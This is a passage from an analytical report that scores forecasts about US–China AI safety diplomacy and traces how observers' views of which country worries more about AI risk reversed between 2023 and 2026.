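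The question about a Chinese lab has a baseline score of only 25.5 on Metaculus, probably mostly because it resolved early. Metaculus usually spreads the score over a question's planned life, and only 38% of that time had passed. If it did so here, the community's forecast averaged about 79%, which would make the Brier score 0.044 instead of 0.029. The 83% forecast was therefore probably not a last-minute change.

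### Forecasts about talks and treaties

Numerical forecasts about what China and the United States would agree on are rarer, and those that have resolved were mostly easy. In January 2022, a crowd-forecasting program at the University of Maryland, later taken over by the RAND research institute, asked whether the two countries would announce a regular dialogue centered on emerging technologies such as AI within six months (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022). The 80 participants' final forecast was 1%. No such dialogue is known from those months, so the forecast's score is 0.0001.

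That final forecast was made at the end of June, when almost no time was left. Less than 17 months later, the two governments announced talks on AI. The 1% was a good forecast for six months of 2022, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it to mean that China would not talk.

In October 2024 Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* also stood at 1% for a treaty before 2025. There was no treaty, so the forecast gets another Brier score of 0.0001. The Metaculus question on commitments at the UK summit resolved no, but it has no Brier score because no probability from before the outcome is known.

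The resolved question that came closest to measuring an attitude was about the United States. Metaculus (2021) asked whether, by 2024, the next Nuclear Posture Review, the American government's main statement of nuclear policy, would explicitly affirm that only humans must make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Forecasters gave this a 78% probability, and the question resolved yes in October 2022. An official attitude can therefore be forecast with a number if the question names a document, a sentence and a deadline. No equivalent question about China is known. Beijing first made such a statement about nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, according to MPR News (2024), and a forecast of that would have been much more useful than another forecast about Chinese laboratories.

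| Question | Displayed forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI lab in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.0289 |
| Frontier AI lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 |
| Frontier Chinese AI model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.0361 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud computers | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| US nuclear review affirms human-only decisions | 78% | Yes | 0.0484 |
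| US–China technology dialogue, January–June 2022 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The first five Brier scores average 0.032. Adding the last two lowers the average to 0.023, although predicting that two rivals won't sign a treaty within a few months requires no insight into China. An average Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were.

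Several forecasts are still open, and they depend heavily on wording. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the two countries would be *party to* a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question gave a 35% chance that the two countries would have *signed* such a treaty by then. For 2040, the figures were 37% for being party to a treaty and 70% for signing one. Signing is easier than ratifying, so some difference makes sense, but one this large may only mean that different people answered. The signing question had just 19 forecasters in January 2025.

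Larger groups have been more doubtful about real limits. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance to an American–Chinese agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029, and 110 gave a 5% chance to a treaty limiting AGI. The AGI question has "before 2030" in its short title, but its full wording includes all of 2030, so people would dispute whether a treaty signed in mid-2030 counted. Both forecasts predate the incident channel of September 2026.

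A low probability of a treaty doesn't show which government the forecasters expect to refuse. Suppose a forecaster gives Washington a 10% chance of proposing a limit and Beijing a 50% chance of accepting it. The chance of a treaty is then 5%. If the two numbers are swapped, the chance is still 5%, but the forecaster now thinks Beijing would probably refuse.

Some displayed probabilities do not reflect anyone's forecast. In 2026, Manifold showed a 25% chance for *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) by the end of 2027, but this was a default setting, not the market's opinion, because no one had traded on it. A machine-written rationale on the same page put the chance at 7%.

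### How secrecy hides a belief about conduct

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), a project of Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has the most instructive numbers about China. Professional forecasters chosen from the top 2% on Metaculus estimated how likely each country was to build an artificial neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI, into its nuclear command and control systems before 2028. To count, the network had to be an essential part of a task such as selecting targets, planning a missile's path or cleaning up signals, and public reporting had to confirm this by 2038.

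The median forecast was 15% for China and 20% for the United States. A reader could easily conclude that the forecasters expected more caution from Beijing. In fact they thought China was the likelier of the two to do it, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems in the way. But they also had to consider whether the public would ever find out. One forecaster's estimates show the effect:

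| Country | Chance of doing it | Chance that it becomes public if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |
| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |

This forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to use neural networks in this way, but gave China a number half as large. The low number mainly reflects the forecaster's belief about Chinese secrecy.

We can't tell from the group's 15% forecast how likely it thought conduct was. The 15% could come from a 75% chance of conduct and a 20% chance of disclosure, or from a 30% chance of conduct and a 50% chance of disclosure.

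Scoring can then favor a forecaster who was wrong about China. If China does it and it never becomes public, the question resolves no. The forecaster who gave 10.5% scores 0.011, while someone who believed that China would never do such a thing and gave 1% gets a much better score of 0.0001.

Similarly, Wehsener and colleagues report an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028, but the forecasters generally thought the real probability was higher and that a test might stay hidden. Their 5% chance that China would formally abandon its promise not to use nuclear weapons first is easier to interpret, because doing so would normally require a public statement.

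A forecaster could think a Chinese company is unlikely to publicly cancel a training run and still believe its engineers are afraid, because the company could also hold back in secret.

### The verdicts together

The table lists the verdicts on claims about summits, bilateral talks, the AI race and Chinese restraint. "Willingness" means willingness to take part in safety diplomacy. Summit claims that received different verdicts at different meetings have one row each.

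| Claim | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| China will not come to AI safety summits. | Failed for Bletchley, Seoul and Paris; New Delhi unscored | Underrated willingness |
| China will not sign the main joint text. | Failed for Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi; held up for Seoul | Underrated willingness |
| China will not join testing arrangements. | Held up for Bletchley and Seoul | None |
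| Beijing will not meet Washington on AI risk. | Failed | Underrated willingness |
| Beijing will not agree on words. | Failed | Underrated willingness |
| Beijing will not agree to a mechanism. | Failed | Underrated willingness |
| The incident channel will not be working by 3 December 2026. | Cannot be scored | Unknown |
| Beijing will not accept a limit. | Held up | None |
| Talks will show shared alarm. | Held up in part | Overrated concern |
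| China's leaders give no weight to any danger from AI. | Failed | Underrated concern |
| China's leaders give no weight to loss of control. | Held up in part | Underrated concern |
| China is mainly racing the United States. | Held up in part | May have overrated rivalry |
| The Chinese state is racing to AGI. | Cannot be scored | Unknown |
| Non-Western countries pose no appreciable risk. | Failed | Underrated capability |
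| China lacks the resources to compete on AGI. | Failed | Underrated capability |
| China has no interest in competing on AGI. | Failed for companies; cannot be scored for the state | Underrated ambition |
| The party would rather have narrow AI. | Cannot be scored | Unknown |
| Love of stability will keep China from building unsafe AGI first. | Cannot be scored | Unknown |
| China's leaders take the dangers of AI seriously. | Held up | None |
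| Chinese and Western specialists and officials share the same severe worries. | Held up in part | Overrated similarity |
| China is already holding back frontier AI because of danger. | Failed | Overrated restraint |
| China would join a mutual slowdown. | Cannot be scored | Unknown |

Seven claims underrated China's concern or willingness, and three overrated its concern, its similarity to the West or its restraint. This apparent lean toward pessimism depends on how finely one divides the claims. Five of the seven are stronger or weaker versions of the idea that China will shun safety diplomacy, and counting them as one claim would make the score three against three. The five also overlap in the way the two Metaculus questions do, since governments that agree on a hotline have nearly always met first.

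The table also shows how propositions fared rather than how people did, because many of the propositions have no named author. The failed propositions that do have one, such as Connor Leahy's remark about non-Western countries, are mostly about capability.

Modest forecasts by named people did better. Oliver Dowden expected China to come to Bletchley, Alex Krasodomski expected no binding commitments there, and Melanie Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November 2026. On the evidence so far, all three were right. But each forecaster appears only once or twice, and none gave a number.

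### What a fair test would need

Such a small, hand-picked sample can still refute sweeping claims. One binding rule can disprove the claim that China's leaders don't care about any danger at all, however the scorer found the rule. The sample can also show that analysts have erred in both directions, but not how often they do so or whether sceptics or optimists judge better, because a different choice of quotations could have reversed the balance.

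Picking statements at random would remove the bias, but there would still be too few of them. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes ten independent forecasts at 80%, six or fewer will come true about 12% of the time, so a hit rate of 60% would be weak evidence of poor calibration. With 50 such forecasts, a hit rate of 60% or lower would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. No one in this record has close to 50 scored judgments on Chinese attitudes.

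A fair test would therefore involve asking people with opposite views of China the same 50 or more questions and recording their probabilities on a fixed day, well before the answers are likely to be known. The questions would have to concern separate decisions, so that one surprise couldn't settle a dozen of them, and both camps should help write them. Suitable questions include whether regulators will make the "circuit breakers" in China's safety framework compulsory by the end of 2028, and whether both governments will name contact points for the incident channel by the end of 2027.

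Where secrecy matters, forecasters should give separate probabilities that the conduct will occur and that it will be disclosed if it occurs. Only the product of the two can be scored with confidence, but the separate numbers would keep readers from mistaking secrecy for restraint. Where Beijing's choice depends on Washington's, the question should be conditional, such as "If the United States proposes an equal limit on training runs without new chip controls, will China accept it within a year?" Metaculus has already used this format in *US TikTok ban or forced sale*, where 11 forecasters put the chance of an AI treaty at 1% if the ban or sale happened and 5% if it didn't. When the condition was met, Metaculus scored the first forecast and annulled the second.

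The test also needs a benchmark, because Chinese policy on severe AI risk usually changes slowly, and a forecaster could do well by always expecting nothing new. One option is a benchmark that gives every new rule, treaty or halted model a 5% chance. If the China specialists' average Brier score were no better than the benchmark's, their knowledge of China would not have improved their forecasts. Asking the specialists the same questions about American agencies and developers would show whether they were misjudging China in particular or governments and companies in general.

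## Measuring how quickly the perceived gap reverses

Chinese policy on severe AI risk changes slowly, but foreign opinion of it has changed much faster. The *perceived gap* is the difference observers believe exists between Chinese and American concern about AI risk. A *reversal* is a change in which country they think is more concerned. There seem to have been several reversals since 2023, some only months apart.

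### How to date a reversal

The scorer collects dated statements by informed observers about which country worries more and labels each one "China", "United States" or "neither". Statements about "the West" count for the United States. The scorer then leaves out those labelled "neither" and takes the view shared by at least two of the latest three as the majority view. A reversal happens when the majority changes sides. Using three statements keeps a single striking article from counting as a reversal. The true date of a reversal can only be narrowed to the period between two texts.

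The scorer should also note which Chinese and which Americans each observer compared, and which danger they had in mind.

A second series records what institutions in each country did. Observers may notice a new Chinese rule years later or never, so combining actions and opinions in one series would make it impossible to tell whether the opinions followed events.

### What observers said

In November 2023, eight days after Andrew Yao and other scientists called for tighter regulation of advanced AI, Bill Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that their call had surprised some observers because people in China voice such fears less often than people in the West. By August 2024, Sheehan saw mounting evidence that China shared the fears, which had been unclear for most of the previous five years, but he didn't say where they were stronger.

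In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The next month JD Vance attacked "authoritarian regimes", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attached great importance to AI safety, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. A government's praise of itself doesn't belong in the series, but some observers came to a similar view. In August Brian Tse told Americans in an op-ed that China was taking AI safety seriously and that they must do the same. In November, Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) contrasted Xi's proposal for a global AI body with Washington's rejection of international regulation.

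On 4 March 2026, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) gave the opposite picture. It described Chinese policymakers and the public as optimistic, while many in the West worried about jobs or about humanity in general. The blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes the article's figures from a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

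On 11 May the Los Angeles Times published Jake Sullivan's remark that the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans. Three days later the New York Times ran an interview with Kyle Chan of Brookings under the headline "Why China Isn't Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers", as noted in the blog post *America and China have different attitudes about and approaches to AI* (2026). At about the same time, Sheehan described nearly the reverse in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writing that fear of unemployment had "shot up" over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as he could tell, high officials. Informed observers can disagree this much within a month, so some of the variation in any series of such judgments is noise.

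In mid-September, *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, contrasted American worry about the end of humanity with the views of engineers at top Chinese labs, some of whom saw the apocalypse as "a first-world problem". Two weeks later, The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many in China found doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western.

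The perceived gap changed again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, while Xi asked him to help keep AI under human control.

Under the three-statement rule, China became the more concerned country on 1 November 2025, and the United States replaced it 191 days later, on 11 May 2026. The Shenzhen statement hasn't caused another reversal because the two September reports still outnumber it.

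The reversal depends on the Reuters report, which compares what two governments wanted from international bodies, not how worried they were. Without that report, China never gains a majority. A larger or randomly chosen set of texts could also move both dates.

### What institutions did

China's institutions moved consistently toward addressing AI risk. The science ministry issued norms in September 2021, Xi announced his initiative in October 2023, the Third Plenum followed in July 2024, and the AI Safety Governance Framework has come out every September since 2024. In the latest edition, published on 14 September 2026, the regulator noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception and of acting on people's behalf, according to Mint.

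American federal policy changed direction. Biden issued his executive order on AI in 2023, Trump revoked it in January 2025, and by May 2026 the White House was looking for a way to talk to Beijing about AI emergencies.

Neither series shows which country is more concerned. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that technical research on frontier safety has deeper roots in the United States, while China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Two observers could therefore rank the countries in opposite orders on the same day, and both be right, if one counted research papers and the other counted rules.

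### Eight days or 138

A judgment by Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at CSIS, shows how much an interval depends on where one stops counting. On 11 May 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He explained that they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race and thought the United States had to speed up to win it. Several later events could count as the end of that judgment:

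- **The same day:** The article that quoted Mehta also quoted a senior administration official, who had told reporters on Sunday that the two countries "should establish a channel of communication" on AI.
- **Three days later:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as reported by Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
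- **Eight days later:** The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **138 days later:** On 26 September the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Counting to 24 September, when the leaders met, gives 136 days.

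The longest figure mostly measures how long diplomats took to start formal talks that their leaders had already approved. The eight-day figure is the better estimate of how long the judgment was useful for predicting whether those talks would happen.

Mehta's description could still be right, because a president can open talks that most policymakers oppose. Without a survey of policymakers, nobody can tell how many supported the talks. That week Semafor found that even people who saw value in a channel were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines.

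Brookings (2026) called the May agreement a significant summit outcome that had received little attention. Many people who had read Mehta's remark therefore probably kept relying on it after it was out of date.

The September announcement also came 12 days after the Chinese foreign ministry's "fearmongering" rebuke, but it didn't require a change of position in that time. Beijing had confirmed its agreement to a dialogue 118 days before the rebuke. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) mentioned at the time that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI governance on 24 September. The new edition of the safety framework came out on the same day as the rebuke.

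### Who changed?

When opinion seems to reverse, China may have changed, the United States may have changed, or observers may have started noticing something that was already there. Timing alone often can't separate these explanations. For example, Trump revoked Biden's order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

Two checks help show whether a country's conduct explains a change in how observers rank it. The first is whether observers would have changed their ranking even if the country had done nothing new since the earlier date. If so, its conduct doesn't explain the change. The second is the age of the evidence. When observers cite documents that are already years old, their attention has probably changed more than the country has.

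The surprise in late 2023 at Chinese concern about AI risk mostly fits the third explanation, because Yao's first warnings, Gao Wen's paper on self-improving AI and the science ministry's norms all date from 2021 or earlier. But Sheehan also reports that Yao spoke more often and more urgently in 2023, so China's scientists had changed somewhat too.

In 2025, Beijing looked like the more serious government mainly because of changes in the United States. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order and Vance's speech in Paris would have made Beijing look more serious by comparison even if China had done nothing new after 2024. If Washington had kept Biden's policies, China's new safety association and revised framework would have narrowed the gap but probably not reversed it.

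Some evidence points to a change in China as well. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Beijing cycles between favoring control and favoring growth as its view of its own technological and economic position changes. According to the Carnegie Endowment's introduction to the paper, R1 gave China's leaders new confidence. They encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster but also promised to create and improve AI laws. Singer and Sheehan's argument seems to imply that Beijing would loosen its controls if it felt behind again. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since Beijing responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by telling Chinese companies to catch up but still updated its safety framework.

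The clearest case of American change came in spring 2026. People in government and industry saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Sullivan, who had found the Trump administration uninterested in AI talks with China, told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". He was no longer in office, but the senior official's wish for a channel and Bessent's announcement support his account.

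However, the Trump administration had become more willing to talk about AI risk but no more willing to slow AI down. Bessent was worried about what non-state actors might do with the models, not about models escaping control. In the same interview he called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. By September Trump was describing efforts to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times.

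Mint reported that Mythos also alarmed Beijing, but named no official who said so. Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and in August Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, said it had matched it. Observers therefore saw one government seeking talks and another trying to catch up, although both may have been reacting to the same fear.

In September 2026, the change came from American developers. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety standards (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Amodei's essay followed six days later. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested to the Wall Street Journal that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because they are further ahead. If she is right, the gap between the two countries' developers partly reflects the models they have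 built and could shrink as Chinese models improve.

The slowdown debate also made more people look at China. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Thompson spent two weeks questioning a dozen specialists because people in the industry kept defending American strategy with claims about a country they admitted they didn't know well. The specialists disagreed. Sheehan told him that Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close, while China's leaders don't start by assuming that it is. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, thought Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believe and expected to borrow American work on alignment and security. Such companies could believe in the danger and still seem unconcerned.

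**November 2026.** None of the three explanations works well for Shenzhen. Reuters had described almost the same contrast between Xi and Washington a year earlier, and Xi had been calling for human control since 2023. Trump's position was also less one-sided than the contrast suggests. He said of AI that "we have to watch it", and in the Chinese account of the meeting he called for cooperation on the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main difference from September was that reporters quoted presidents instead of the heads of AI companies.

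### Different people, different answers

The Shenzhen example raises the broader objection that the perceived gap may never have reversed, and observers may only have been quoting different people. The table compares each group only with its counterpart in the other country and shows which country seemed more concerned.

| Group | 2023–24 | 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
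| Governments | United States | China | Both alarmed by Mythos | China, at least in words |
| Developers | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| Public | Unclear | United States | United States | United States |

The government row starts with the Geneva talks of May 2024, which disappointed the Americans. The developer row starts with how little safety work China's leading companies published that year. Chinese safety research has grown since then, and Thorbecke reports that monthly papers on frontier safety rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But over the past year, only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases.

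The evidence on public opinion comes from polls about AI in general, so we can infer little from it about attitudes to loss of control. Besides the KPMG survey, Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Qian warns that in a society that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. Semafor's *'FOBO' is driving China's AI anxiety* gives an example from 2026, when Chinese people rushed to install an AI agent called Open Claw. Many observers saw this as enthusiasm, but a Beijing analyst called it "closer to grassroots career panic".

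The objection is largely right. Only the government row reverses, and it does so when the United States changes presidents. Attitudes appear to reverse between August 2025 and March 2026 in large part because the two pieces covered different things. Tse wrote mostly about what the Chinese state had done, while the New York Times also covered the public and counted worries about jobs.

But the objection doesn't explain everything, because Sullivan was describing a single group, the Trump administration, whose view changed within weeks. Governments decide whether to hold talks and which chips to sell, so a reversal in the government row matters more for policy than stability in the other two. The perceived gap is by definition what observers believe, so an American official who takes a report about cheerful Chinese consumers as evidence of Beijing's attitude may act on it, even if no one in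 China has changed their mind.

### How long a judgment stays useful

Three judgments about the gap went out of date fairly quickly. Mehta's lasted eight days as a guide to whether talks would happen. The majority view that China was the more concerned country lasted 191 days, or about six months, which is the median of the three. The view that Washington worried more than Beijing, which the Geneva talks supported, lasted about eight months, until Trump took office.

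That figure is too low as a general estimate because it leaves out judgments that haven't been reversed. In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that catching up with the United States remained a top priority for Beijing, and that Chinese companies published less safety work than American ones. Both judgments still seem right more than two years later. Including them raises the median to about eight months. An average can't be calculated yet because the last two periods haven't ended.

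The series doesn't establish that reversals are speeding up. It has one statement from 2023 and several from 2026, and a reversal can't appear to take less time than the gap between two texts. More frequent reporting would make the intervals look shorter even if opinion changed no faster than before.

Most of these changes followed an event, such as a change of president, the release of a powerful model or a summit. It therefore makes more sense to recheck judgments after such events than at fixed intervals. A claim about whether the two governments will talk may need checking within days of a summit, while one about China's safety guidance can probably wait for the next annual edition of the framework.

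A judgment about the gap is easier to recheck if it specifies the date, the people and the danger. "China is less worried than America" specifies none of these. A better version would be "In September 2026, the heads of some leading American AI companies were publicly more alarmed about losing control of AI than their Chinese counterparts were." Later events can make that sentence a poor guide to what either group thinks now, though they can't make it false.
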